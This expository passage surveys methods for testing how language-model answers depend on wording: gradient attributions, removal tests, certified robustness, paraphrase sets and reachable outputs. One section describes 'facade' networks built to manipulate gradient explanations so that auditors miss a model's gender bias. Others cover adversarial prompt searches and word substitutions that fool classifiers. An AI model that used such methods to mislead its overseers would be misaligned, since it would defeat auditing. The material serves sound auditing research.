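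Defining a most sensitive direction requires choosing a reference metric $R$, which gives a change $\delta$ the length $\sqrt{\delta^TR\delta}$. The most sensitive direction is the $\delta$ that maximises $\delta^TG\delta / \delta^TR\delta$. If the coordinates change, $R$ has to change with them. Most studies use the identity matrix for $R$, which gives ordinary distance in whatever coordinates training produced. Picozzi tested how this choice affects directions for steering a model's output. He recovered the original direction to within $10^{-12}$ when he transformed $R$ along with the coordinates, but the direction changed substantially when he reset $R$ to the identity.

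The results of gradient times input and integrated gradients also depend on which input is treated as zero, so that choice needs to be stated. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two digit classifiers that compute the same function, one on pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other on the same values shifted to between −1 and 0. Their plain gradients are identical, but gradient times input differs between them, and so do integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline, because zero means black for one network and white for the other. Integrated gradients agree when both networks use a black image as the baseline. Text has no obvious equivalent of a black image, since an all-zero embedding doesn't represent a blank space or any particular word.

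It is less clear how much the choice of coordinates matters in practice. Picozzi switched off features inside Pythia-410M, a small open model, 303 times and measured the KL divergence each time. The estimate from the pullback metric had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured divergence. The size of the feature's activation, which depends on the coordinates, had a rank correlation of 0.896. The experiment didn't test gradient norms, so it doesn't show how much the coordinates distort a ranking of tokens by gradient norm.

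### Confident answers with flat gradients

Suppose that a model rejects a loan application with a logit gap of 10 between "no" and "yes". Changing "unemployed" to "employed" would lower the gap by 15, and the gap is exactly linear along the way. The rejection depends wholly on that word, but only one of the three measures below shows it:

| Measure | Before the edit | Linear or second-order estimate after | True value after |
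|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 10 | −5 | −5 |
| Probability of "no" | 0.99995 | 0.9993 | 0.0067 |
| KL divergence from the original prediction | 0 | 0.005 | 5.0 |

The probability curve is nearly flat here, as it was at the gap of 6 in the earlier example. A second applicant has a gap of 1, and their form contains an incidental word that moves the gap by 0.1. The estimated change in probability for that word is 0.02, almost 30 times the estimate for "unemployed".

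The logit gap and Fisher Scope both avoid this flattening. The Fisher matrix shrinks towards zero as the prediction nears certainty, but Liu and colleagues use only its top direction, which always has length one.

The gap can also be flat, because earlier parts of the network can saturate. Suppose the gap is $10\tanh(u)$, where $u$ measures the evidence of unemployment in the form, and $u$ is 4, all of it from the word "unemployed". The gap is then 9.99 and almost flat, yet erasing the word reduces it to zero and makes the two answers equally likely. Integrated gradients recover the full drop, as they did for the score that levelled off at an input of 1.

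If the form also says "no current employer", and that phrase contributes another 4, even actually deleting one piece of evidence can fail to show that the model relies on it. The gap stays at 9.99 after deleting either one alone, but drops to zero after deleting both.

### Large gradients where the answer isn't

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew which part of each image mattered. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The digit is at the top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest.

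Their classifiers labeled 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking out the pattern rarely changed a prediction. But the gradients highlighted the pattern as well as the digit. When the researchers trained new models on images with the digit always at the top, their gradients highlighted only the digit.

In this effect, which they call feature leakage, the gradient at one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. They prove, for a simplified dataset and a very wide network with one hidden layer, that a classifier that separates the classes by the largest possible margin can have equally large gradients at every position where the informative feature might appear. The gradient is zero only at positions where the feature never appears.

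These gradients are correct as derivatives. A stroke of a digit drawn over the pattern might well change the score, and the gradient measures that sensitivity rather than what the pattern itself contributed. Similarly, the score $s = a + b$ has gradient $(1, 1)$ at the input $(1, 0)$, although the second number contributes nothing. On a loan form, "none" in a field for criminal convictions could have a large gradient because other entries in that field would matter a lot.

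Training the classifiers to withstand small worst-case perturbations largely removed the leakage, and their gradients then highlighted only the digit. The experiments tested only image classifiers, so they don't show how common leakage is in language models. But text shares the relevant property, since an important word can appear almost anywhere in a prompt.

### Models built to mislead

A developer who wants to hide what a model relies on can also manipulate its gradients. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) trained a small second network, called a facade, to have large gradients at chosen words while giving every class nearly the same score. They then merged it with a BERT classifier by summing the two networks' outputs. The original classifier still determines nearly all of the merged model's predictions, but most of the gradient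 comes from the facade.

In one dimension, for example, adding the ripple $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to a score never changes the score by more than 0.01, but it can change the slope by up to 10. Differentiating the gap between logits instead doesn't help, because the gap can contain the same kind of ripple. Wang and colleagues' token scores already used the gradient of the loss, which doesn't change when all logits shift by the same amount.

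The table shows how often the first word of the input received the highest score, before and after they added a facade that targets it:

| Task | Accuracy | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 92.7% → 92.8% | 8.3% → 99.5% | 2.2% → 2.8% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 90.7% → 90.5% | 0.6% → 98.3% | 0.3% → 2.5% |
| Question answering (exact match) | 77.0% → 77.0% | 0.5% → 49.0% | 5.6% → 5.6% |
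| Surgeon or physician, from a biography | 95.9% → 95.5% | 5.8% → 97.4% | 1.0% → 2.9% |

For the last task, the researchers made the classifier rely on gender by removing most of the female surgeons and male physicians from its training data. An auditor who looked at the merged model's gradients would see the first word of the biography stand out and could miss the bias.

Integrated gradients were much more reliable, probably because a ripple mostly averages out along the path, but they could still mislead. When Wang and colleagues also trained the original sentiment classifier to have small gradients, integrated gradients ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of cases. Editing the input is more reliable still, because the merged models made the same predictions as the originals on 99% of the sentiment inputs and 98% of the sentence pairs. Changing "he" to "she" in the biographies should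 therefore still expose a dependence on gender.

### How removal tests work

Researchers usually check token scores by deleting the highest-scoring words and measuring how much the prediction weakens, or by keeping only those words and measuring how much of the prediction remains. The benchmark for the Jacobian Scopes was a deletion test. Both tests need a comparison with randomly chosen words, because removing almost any part of a text weakens the prediction somewhat.

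*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) illustrates the second kind with the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". The model gives "positive" a score of 0.78 for the whole phrase and 0.50 for an empty one. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, so these two words preserve $0.22/0.28$, or 79%, of the effect. If they preserve more of the effect than 46 of 50 random word pairs do, their win rate is 92%. Words chosen at random would have an expected win rate of 50%.

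However, "gorgeous seductive" isn't a normal film review. The model has seen few such fragments in training, so its score may reflect the broken text as much as the missing words. In the same illustration, filling the gaps with words from other reviews gives "gorgeous a seductive an". The score falls to 0.61, the preserved share to 39% and the win rate to 68%. Basu and Chakraborty regard such filled-in text as closer to normal input than a deletion. It keeps the original length, but it is hardly more natural.

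With image classifiers, one can retrain the model on the damaged images so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Shah and colleagues did this twice, once keeping the pixels with the largest gradients and once keeping those with the smallest. For standard ResNets on two photograph datasets, keeping the largest-gradient pixels gave worse accuracy than keeping the smallest-gradient ones whenever fewer than 40% of the pixels were kept. But retraining produces a different model, so the result shows which pixels contain information about the class and is only indirect evidence of which ones the original model used. Retraining would also take far too much computation for most language models.

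### Tests on language models

Basu and Chakraborty ran their test on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The tasks were judging the sentiment of short and long film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI), and sorting news by topic. They kept the 20% of tokens ranked highest by either gradient or attention weight, deleted the rest, and compared the result with those from 50 random selections.

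The chosen tokens did worse than random ones in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method. Gradients account for 14 of these 18, which is half of all gradient results. In many of the bad cases, the gradient was largest at function words near the start of the text, such as "a", rather than at words such as "gorgeous". Several of the 14 win rates are between 45% and 50%, so they may be no different from chance, but even chance is a poor result for a method meant to find important words.

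Gradients did very well on e-SNLI with Llama 3.1 8B, where their win rate was 97.2%, but with GPT-2 it was 29.5%. GPT-2 is a weak test of faithfulness on this task, though, because its answers are close to guesses, and it makes little sense to look for the words behind a guess. In a separate trial with three versions of the instructions, GPT-2 got 31% to 34% of the answers right, about what guessing among three labels would give, and the gradient's win rate was 15%, 24% or 69% depending on the version.

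The results also depended on whether words were deleted or filled in. For Llama 3.2 3B on e-SNLI, the attention weights' win rate fell from 86.4% with deletion to 42.6% with filling in, while the gradient's stayed at about 83%. On long reviews, filling in mostly gave higher win rates than deletion, perhaps because deleting four-fifths of a long text does more damage. A result that holds under both procedures is therefore better evidence than a high score under one.

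We can't judge the scores by whether they look right to people. On e-SNLI, Basu and Chakraborty found no correlation between a method's win rate and its overlap with the words that people had marked as important. They tested three models on about 400 examples each.

Softer forms of removal have a different weakness, which is that they favor methods that give higher scores. Some tests zero out each word's embedding at random, using the word's score as the probability of keeping it. A method that scores three words at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 keeps 2.4 of them on average, while one that scores them at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 keeps only 0.8. The first method preserves more of the prediction simply because it keeps more of the text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* corrects for this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that all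 methods keep the same number of words on average. With that correction, no method was consistently best at finding words sufficient to preserve the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

Rewriting the text keeps it mostly natural. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) compares four ways of removing the highlighted words: deleting them, replacing them with a neutral token, blocking the model's attention to them, and having an editor model replace them with other words. The ranking of attribution methods was consistent when an editor made the changes, but differed significantly under the other three procedures. For an instruction-tuned model, only the edited texts still resembled normal input. But an editor also adds new evidence. If it changes "dull" to "thrilling", the effect on the answer combines the loss of "dull" with the addition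 of "thrilling".

Since the answer depends on the edit, it makes sense to specify the edit when defining faithfulness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls token scores faithful if they predict the effects of a stated family of edits to within a stated tolerance. The edits must be of a kind used in the model's training, such as masked words for a model trained with masks. The paper concludes that gradient methods fail this definition because they measure sensitivity to much smaller changes than people make. That conclusion is too broad, given the 97.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, but the difference in the size of the changes is a good reason not to assume that gradient methods meet the definition.

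Few off-the-shelf models have been trained on deliberately damaged prompts, so the safest edits produce ordinary text. For example, to test whether an applicant's first name affected a loan decision, one can replace it with other first names and run the model again.

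## Which inputs count as having the same meaning?

Showing that an answer depends on wording requires comparing texts that differ only in wording. A text's meaning-preserving set contains the real texts that count as having the same meaning for the purpose at hand. If a model rejects a loan application but accepts another text from the application's meaning-preserving set, the wording changed the decision. But if the other text has a different meaning, both decisions may be correct.

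No known procedure lists every input that has the same meaning as an arbitrary text, so researchers use approximations. All of them include some inputs with a different meaning and omit some with the same meaning.

### Why pixels are easier than words

Image researchers approximate the set of pictures with the same meaning as an original by taking all pictures whose pixels each differ from it by at most a small amount, say 2 steps on a scale of 255. Every point in this region is a picture that people can't tell from the original, so the region includes no pictures with a different meaning. It does leave out many pictures of the same thing, such as the same photograph shifted sideways.

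Text has no such region, because token embeddings are isolated points. Almost no point near "employed" corresponds to a word, and *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) notes that even a mixture of two tokens is generally not a token. Token embeddings may not even lie on a smooth surface connecting one word to another. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* cites statistical tests that reject this hypothesis for raw token embeddings.

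Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. Small edits can also change the meaning a great deal, so the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Adding "not" to "The applicant is employed" changes one token and reverses the meaning, while rewriting the sentence as "The applicant has a job" changes more tokens and keeps the meaning.

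### Cases that test the notion

A series of small rewordings can add up to a large change in meaning. Suppose a form says the applicant "usually" pays on time, and someone changes this to "often", then to "fairly often", then to "sometimes". A reader might accept that each change preserves the meaning, but an applicant who sometimes pays on time is a worse risk than one who usually does.

Soatto and colleagues define a meaning as an equivalence class, a group of sentences that a chosen classifier puts together. Equivalence is transitive, so either all four versions of the form have the same meaning or one of the steps between them crosses into another class. The definition thus puts a sharp boundary between two sentences that readers can hardly tell apart. Comparing every candidate with the original text avoids the drift. Sameness of meaning is then no longer transitive, but this isn't a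 problem because the meaning-preserving set is defined for one original text.

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used the original text to fix the permitted substitutes for each word. An earlier attack on text classifiers had replaced words one at a time and looked up the substitutes again after each change, so one change could permit or forbid the next. Jia and colleagues judged the resulting set of texts too hard to define.

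Some words are synonyms only in certain contexts. TextFooler, a program that swaps words for near-synonyms until a classifier makes a mistake, changed "surprisingly romantic ride" in a film review to "surprisingly sappy motorbike". "Ride" can refer to a motorbike, but in a film review it means the experience of watching the film.

Whether changing a name changes the question depends on the prompt. Replacing "Maria" with "John" in "Maria has 3 apples and buys 4 more" leaves the sum the same, but replacing "Marie Curie" with "Albert Einstein" in "Where was Marie Curie born?" makes it a different question with a different answer.

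Morris and colleagues treat a misspelling as harmless if people can correct it, as they can with "unemployd". But a one-letter typo can also turn "not employed" into "now employed", which reverses the meaning, and readers would not notice the error.

Two texts can be equivalent by three separate standards. They have the same meaning if readers agree that they say the same thing. They have the same correct answer if a perfect respondent would answer both the same way. They have the same meaning for a particular task if they agree on everything that should matter for that task.

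| Edit | Same meaning | Same correct answer | Same meaning for this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maria" to "John" in a sum | no | yes | yes |
| "Marie Curie" to "Albert Einstein" in a question about a birthplace | no | no | no |
| Income from 50,000 to 90,000, where either is enough for the loan | no | yes | no |
| "why" to "wherefore", where the task is to date the English | yes | no | no |
| "unemployed" to "unemployd" on a loan form | yes | yes | yes |
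| "not employed" to "now employed" on a loan form | no | usually not | no |

The "wherefore" example comes from Morris and colleagues. Two inputs can have the same correct answer without having the same meaning, as with "What is 3 + 4?" and "How many days are in a week?" Comparing answers is still convenient for classifiers, and *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) does this, calling an altered text valid if it keeps the original's class label.

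The meaning-preserving set uses the task standard, so someone has to decide what the task should take into account, and people can disagree about that. Soatto and colleagues note that even for plain meaning, two annotators may give the same sentence contrary meanings.

### What control theory offers

Engineers who study control ask which outputs they can bring about by choosing a system's inputs. The reachable set contains every output that some allowed input can produce. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, apply the idea to language models. They hold a text $x_0$ fixed, put up to $k$ tokens $u$ in front of it, and define

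$$R^k(x_0) = \{\, y : \text{the model continues } u + x_0 \text{ with } y \text{ for some } u \text{ of at most } k \text{ tokens} \,\}$$

Their experiments looked at one output token at a time, with greedy decoding. The fixed texts were short passages from Wikipedia. The researchers searched for prompts of up to three tokens by building them backwards from the passage, and for prompts of four to ten tokens with a gradient-guided search. For the model Falcon-7b, the search succeeded this often:

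| Target token | Reached with at most 10 added tokens |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next (5,000 passages) | 97.2% |
| The 75 tokens that the model ranked highest (25 passages) | at least 89.4% |
| A token drawn evenly from the whole ranking | 46.4% |

For all three models tested, including Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, the figures were above 97% for the true next token and above 85% for the 75 most likely tokens. Adding a few tokens sometimes made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. Among the tokens that the search reached, low-ranked tokens did not need longer prompts than high-ranked ones.

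All these figures are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt would work. Proving that an output is unreachable is harder. Bhargava and colleagues do so for a single attention layer, but not for a whole model. They show that a target output is unreachable if the fixed text moves the layer's output beyond a certain limit in directions perpendicular to the target. This limit grows in proportion to $k$ and depends on the largest singular values of the layer's weight matrices.

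Bhargava and colleagues also allow any string of tokens as a prompt, including gibberish. Their results show how much someone who searches hard for the right prompt can control these 2023 models, but provide little evidence about what happens when someone rephrases a question.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, estimate reachable sets by sampling inputs and recording the outputs. They divide the possible outputs into $N$ bins and ignore any bin that the sampled inputs reach with probability below $p$. The chance that $m$ independent samples all miss one particular bin above that threshold is at most $(1-p)^m$, so the chance of missing any of the $N$ bins is at most $N(1-p)^m$. To keep this below $\delta$, one needs

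$$m \ge \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}$$

and at least $N$ samples in any case. With ten bins and both $p$ and $\delta$ at 5%, 104 samples are enough. The calculation requires no knowledge of the model's internals.

In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, users asked for a story with a given formality between 0 and 1. After each attempt, they told the model the story's score and whether it was too formal or too informal. A level of formality counted as controllable if the model could reach it from at least 90% of opening texts. Without examples in the prompt, none of the three models covered the whole range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B didn't.

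A model can produce every level of formality and still rarely produce the one the user asked for. In a single turn without examples, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, while choosing a formality at random would miss by 0.33.

The guarantee holds only for the distribution of inputs that the user chose to sample. For a control engineer this is a mild condition, since a valve opens between 0% and 100% and the question is what the plant will do. With wording, the difficulty lies at the other end. The output is a single answer score $s$, and the hard part is to say which inputs are allowed. If $M(x)$ is the meaning-preserving set of a prompt $x$, one would like to know the range of

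$$\{\, s(x') : x' \in M(x) \,\}$$

If the score is a logit gap and its whole range over $M(x)$ lies above zero, no rewording in $M(x)$ changes the answer. But if $M(x)$ includes every string of tokens, some of them may produce nearly any answer, and if it contains only $x$, the answer never changes. The value of a claim about a model's stability therefore depends on how $M(x)$ is defined.

### Five working definitions

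| Working definition | Wrongly admits | Wrongly excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym lists | words that fit another context, and small shifts that add up across a text | changes of sentence structure, such as "has no job" for "unemployed" |
| Balls around embeddings | points that are no word, and opposites with similar embeddings | synonyms with distant embeddings, and any change in the number of tokens |
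| Generated paraphrases | rewrites whose errors the checker misses | wordings that the generator never produces |
| Closeness under a proxy model | changes that the proxy hardly registers, possibly including a "not" | changes of style or length that move the proxy's embedding |
| Subspaces learned from paraphrases | kinds of meaning change missing from the examples | kinds of rewording missing from the examples |

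Synonym lists and embedding balls are the crudest of the five, but their advantage is that we can sometimes prove something about every member.

### What a certificate covers

Jia and colleagues chose each word's synonyms from its eight nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors adjusted to keep opposites apart. They kept a neighbour only if it lay within a distance limit and did not make the text much less likely according to a language model. Every word in the text could change at once, so a typical film review had $10^{31}$ versions, and the largest number for a single review was $10^{271}$.

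They covered all the versions together by drawing a box around the vectors of each word and its substitutes. Suppose that a word's embedding is $(0, 0)$, its substitutes are at $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, and the score at a point $(a, b)$ is $1.5 - a + b$, with a positive score meaning answer A. The smallest box around the three points runs from 0 to 2 in each coordinate:

| Point | What it is | Score |
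|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | original word | 1.5 |
| (2, 1) | substitute | 0.5 |
| (1, 2) | substitute | 2.5 |
| (2, 0) | corner of the box, no word | −0.5 |

All three words give answer A, but the lowest score in the box is negative, so the method can't certify the answer. In a network, the method computes lower and upper limits for each number in a layer from the limits in the layer before, until it has limits for the final score. The limits widen from layer to layer. A positive lower limit on the final score proves that no combination of listed substitutes changes the answer, but a negative one doesn't show whether any combination does.

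To keep the limits tight, Jia and colleagues trained their classifiers on the worst case the limits allowed. They then searched for substitutions that caused errors. On film reviews, accuracy under this search was 8% for a normally trained classifier, 35% for one trained on extra examples with substitutions, and 75% for one trained with the limits. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 41%, 71% and 75%. All were small classifiers from before large language models.

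The certificate covers only the substitutions on the list, so it doesn't protect against replacing "unemployed" with "has no job". It also covers any listed substitutions that change the meaning, and training a model to ignore these makes it less sensitive to differences that matter. *SAFER* (2020) limits how many words may change at once, which also limits how far small shifts in meaning can add up.

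Later work has extended the guarantees more than it has improved the lists. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) also certifies classifiers against character changes, including some typos. *S-GBT* (2026) still treats a word's nearest neighbours within a fixed distance in embedding space as its synonyms. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies large language models using randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many randomly altered copies of a text. It draws substitutes from WordNet, a database of word senses, and from embedding similarity. It removes the tokens it rates as less informative before certifying the rest, so its guarantee also depends on that filter.

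Defining same-meaning inputs as a ball around an embedding avoids the need to list them. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, gives an exact certification method for a small linear classifier that reads a text token by token. A certificate with radius $\delta$ guarantees that the label stays the same even if every number in every embedding changes by up to $\delta$. Thapliyal leaves the relationship between this radius and edits of real text to calibration.

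If the radius is smaller than the distance to the nearest other word, the ball contains no text except the original, so we learn almost nothing about sensitivity to wording from a failure to certify it. In the "bark" experiment, the prediction changed while the nearest token was still "bark". A radius large enough to reach synonyms may also reach opposites, because words used in similar sentences, such as "employed" and "unemployed", tend to have similar embeddings.

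### Paraphrases and proxy models

A language model can rewrite a text in real sentences and change its structure. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) uses such rewrites to test guard models, which estimate whether a chatbot's reply is safe. One model rewrites the reply with instructions to keep its meaning and tone, and another discards the rewrites that don't. The guard model should give all the remaining rewrites about the same safety score.

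The sampling bound from *GenCtrl* fits this method well. With two possible answers and both $p$ and $\delta$ at 5%, it requires 72 paraphrases. If all 72 are independent draws and give answer A, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of paraphrases from this generator would give B. This result does not cover wordings that the generator avoids, and a generator that writes smooth, standard English will rarely produce the clumsy phrasing of a real applicant.

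A proxy model replaces the judge's verdict with a number. It turns each text into an embedding, and two texts count as having the same meaning if their embeddings are close enough. Morris and colleagues report correlations of 0.78 for the Universal Sentence Encoder and 0.87 for a version of BERT on a standard benchmark of sentence similarity. Those are good results for ranking pairs of sentences, but similar sentences can have different meanings. A proxy can easily place a sentence and its negation close together because they share a topic and nearly all their words. The next section uses this closeness to set a limit on rewording.

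In *LAG-XAI*, Mazurets, Barmak and colleagues (2026) look for a regular pattern in how paraphrasing moves a sentence within such an embedding space. They fit a single map, $x' \approx Ax + t$, that should take the embedding $x$ of any sentence to the embedding $x'$ of its paraphrase. On pairs of Twitter messages, the size of the map's error separated paraphrases from other pairs with an AUC of 0.77, meaning that a randomly chosen paraphrase pair fitted the map better than a randomly chosen other pair 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and a more flexible model reached 84%.

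One fixed map can't describe the meaning-preserving set, because it sends each sentence to a single point, while a sentence has many paraphrases. Paraphrase is also symmetric, so applying the map to a paraphrase should lead back to the original. Mazurets and colleagues describe the map as a turn of about 28 degrees, and a second turn of the same kind generally leads further away from the original.

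### Directions learned from examples

Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, look inside the model under study for directions that vary with meaning but not with wording. They collect variants of an original sentence such as "What is the official language of France?" "Which language holds official status in France?" keeps the meaning, while a question about France's currency or South America's longest river changes it. For each variant, they record how far the last token's hidden state $z$ moves from its value for the original sentence.

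Let $S_{\text{sp}}$ be the average of $\Delta z\,\Delta z^T$ over the variants that keep the meaning, and $S_{\text{sc}}$ the same average over those that change it. The researchers look for directions $v$ that make the ratio

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{v^T S_{\text{sc}}\, v}{v^T (S_{\text{sp}} + \epsilon I)\, v}$$

as large as possible, where the small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose that changes of meaning move the hidden state by an average squared distance of 5 along one direction and 4 along another, and that paraphrases move it by 4 and 1. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the ratios are 1.25 and 4. The method prefers the direction that moves less overall, because wording has little effect on it.

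If the input changes were tiny and spread evenly in all directions, each of these matrices would equal $JJ^T$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the hidden state with respect to the input. Dasgupta and colleagues instead use the changes in the hidden state that real rewordings cause, which avoids the error of the linear estimate.

They tested nine models with 4 to 16 billion parameters on 1,400 groups of synthetic sentences. Half the variants in each group served to find the directions and the other half to test them. The main test replaced the part of a sentence's hidden state that lay along the chosen directions with the same part from another sentence, and measured the KL divergence in the next-token prediction:

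| Source of the replacement | KL divergence, range over nine models |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Sentence with a changed meaning, same group | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| Sentence from another group | 0.97 to 0.99 |

The chosen directions respond much more to meaning than to wording. But replacing the part of the hidden state that lies in the remaining directions also changed the prediction, by similar amounts whether the replacement came from a paraphrase or from a sentence with a changed meaning. Dasgupta and colleagues suspect that some meaning remains there. The result would also fit a model whose prediction depends on wording, which is the dependence a sensitivity study is meant to test for.

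Each group also has only ten meaning-changing variants, which can determine at most ten directions, yet the paper plots 32 per layer for its example group. Most of the variants are easy cases, since a question about rivers means something very different from a question about languages. If none of the variants adds a "not", the chosen directions may not respond to negation.

Using the tested model's own hidden states to identify paraphrases can also hide its errors. If the model is insensitive to "not", adding the word barely changes its hidden state, so the negated sentence counts as a paraphrase. In a wording test limited to such paraphrases, the answer would appear stable even though the model had failed to account for the negation. A separate proxy model can make the same mistake, but its mistakes needn't coincide with the tested model's.

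### When people check the substitutions

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) reports a test in which people labeled 100 film reviews and 100 sentence pairs altered by *TextFooler*. Their labels agreed with those for the original texts in 92% and 85% of cases, respectively, so most of the word substitutions left the correct answer unchanged.

Morris and colleagues asked people the stricter question of whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They avoided asking whether two texts were "similar", because texts that differ in only a few words look similar even when their meanings differ. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those of an older attack averaged 2.70, both below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues consider the minimum for a valid rewording. In half of TextFooler's examples, a grammar checker also found more errors in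 the altered text than in the original.

"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" raised the word and sentence similarity thresholds of the TextFooler attack until people agreed that the meaning was preserved, and added a grammar check. The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Part of this drop would have occurred even if the original substitutions had all preserved meaning, because stricter rules leave fewer substitutions to try. But training a classifier on the original attack's texts lowered its accuracy, while training on the stricter version's texts did not, which suggests that many of the original texts had the wrong label. Some of the remaining successes expose clear faults in the classifier. For example, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" changed a classifier's prediction from negative to positive.

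Higher thresholds still miss some invalid substitutions. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) finds that word embedding similarity detects some types of them poorly. People also make invalid substitutions. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people changed words in texts to make a sentiment classifier fail and succeeded about half the time. According to independent raters, only 58% of the successful texts kept the intended sentiment.

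Low figures like this are partly a result of selection. Suppose that 5% of the substitutions on a list reverse a review's sentiment, and that a classifier changes its prediction on 90% of those and on 3% of the rest. Out of 10,000 substitutions, the prediction changes for 450 that reverse the sentiment and 285 that don't. So even though 95% of the list is correct, 61% of the apparent failures are correct responses to a changed meaning.

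Any search for the rewording that most changes an answer likewise favours texts that the stand-in wrongly accepts as having the same meaning, because a real change of meaning is often enough to change the answer. Checking a random sample of permitted rewordings will therefore underestimate the problem, so people should check the rewordings that the search returns.

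## Which change of wording moves the answer most for a given change of meaning?

One way to find rewordings that flip an answer but hardly change the meaning is to rank changes of wording by how far they move the answer per unit of change in meaning. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) develops this ranking with two models. The target model is the one being tested, and the distance between the proxy model's embeddings of two texts measures the change in meaning. The meaning budget, $\eta$, is the largest such distance allowed for a rewording.

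The paper presents the analysis as a study of attacks, in which someone rewords a sentence to fool a classifier. An auditor can use the same calculation to look for loan applications that a model would decide differently if the applicant had phrased them another way.

### Dividing one metric by another

Texts are isolated points, so neither model has a derivative with respect to wording. The analysis therefore assumes that $q$ numbers, collected in a vector $u$, can describe the small rewordings of a text, with the original at $u = 0$, and that both models' outputs vary smoothly with $u$. Let $J_M$ be the Jacobian of the target's hidden representation with respect to $u$, and $J_P$ the Jacobian of the proxy's embedding. For small $u$, the squared movement of the target is about $u^TAu$ and the squared change in meaning is about $u^TBu$, where

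$$A = J_M^TJ_M, \qquad B = J_P^TJ_P$$

Both matrices are pullback metrics on the same set of rewordings. Doubling $u$ multiplies both quantities by four, so their ratio depends only on the direction of $u$. Its largest value is

$$\lambda^* = \max_{u \neq 0} \frac{u^TAu}{u^TBu}$$

A rewording of the largest allowed size, $\eta$, in the best direction moves the target's representation by $\eta\sqrt{\lambda^*}$. That direction, $u$, satisfies the generalised eigenvalue problem $Au = \lambda^*Bu$, which standard numerical libraries can solve.

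Suppose that a loan form can change in two ways. A step in the first direction changes how the form describes the applicant's job, and a step in the second changes the order of its fields. The matrices are

$$J_M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.04 \end{pmatrix}$$

With a meaning budget of 0.1, the two directions compare as follows:

| | First direction | Second direction |
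|---|---|---|
| Target movement per unit step | 2 | 1 |
| Change in meaning per unit step | 2 | 0.2 |
| Ratio $u^TAu / u^TBu$ | 1 | 25 |
| Longest step within the budget | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Target movement at that step | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The top singular direction of $J_M$ is the first one, because it moves the target twice as far per unit step as reordering the fields does. But it also changes the meaning ten times as fast, so reordering the fields moves the target five times as far within the budget for changes in meaning.

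Defining a most sensitive direction requires a reference metric. The proxy supplies one, which solves part of the problem with units of length. If the coordinates for the rewordings change by $u = T\tilde u$, where $T$ is an invertible matrix, then $A$ becomes $T^TAT$ and $B$ becomes $T^TBT$, so the ratio for any given rewording stays the same. However, $\lambda^*$ still depends on the coordinates of the target's hidden representation, because $A$ measures ordinary distance there.

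### When the proxy misses a change

The problem has no solution if moving in some direction changes the target's representation but not the proxy's embedding. The measured change in meaning is then zero for a step of any length, so the budget sets no limit and the ratio is infinite. A proxy that barely responds causes a milder version of this. If the 0.04 in the example were 0.0004, the ratio would be 2,500 and the budget would allow a step of 5, which is probably too long for a derivative at the starting point to be informative.

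Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari suggest either removing such directions or adding a small number $\nu$ to each diagonal entry of $B$. In their experiments, $\nu$ is a thousandth of the average diagonal entry. With $B = \mathrm{diag}(4, 0)$, $\nu$ is 0.002 and the second direction has a ratio of 500. Making $\nu$ ten times larger or smaller would change that ratio to 50 or 5,000. So when the proxy entirely misses the worst direction, the result mostly reflects the choice of $\nu$. They report that their results were stable over this hundredfold range, which suggests that such directions did not dominate. Adding $\nu$ also brings back some dependence on the coordinates chosen for the rewordings.

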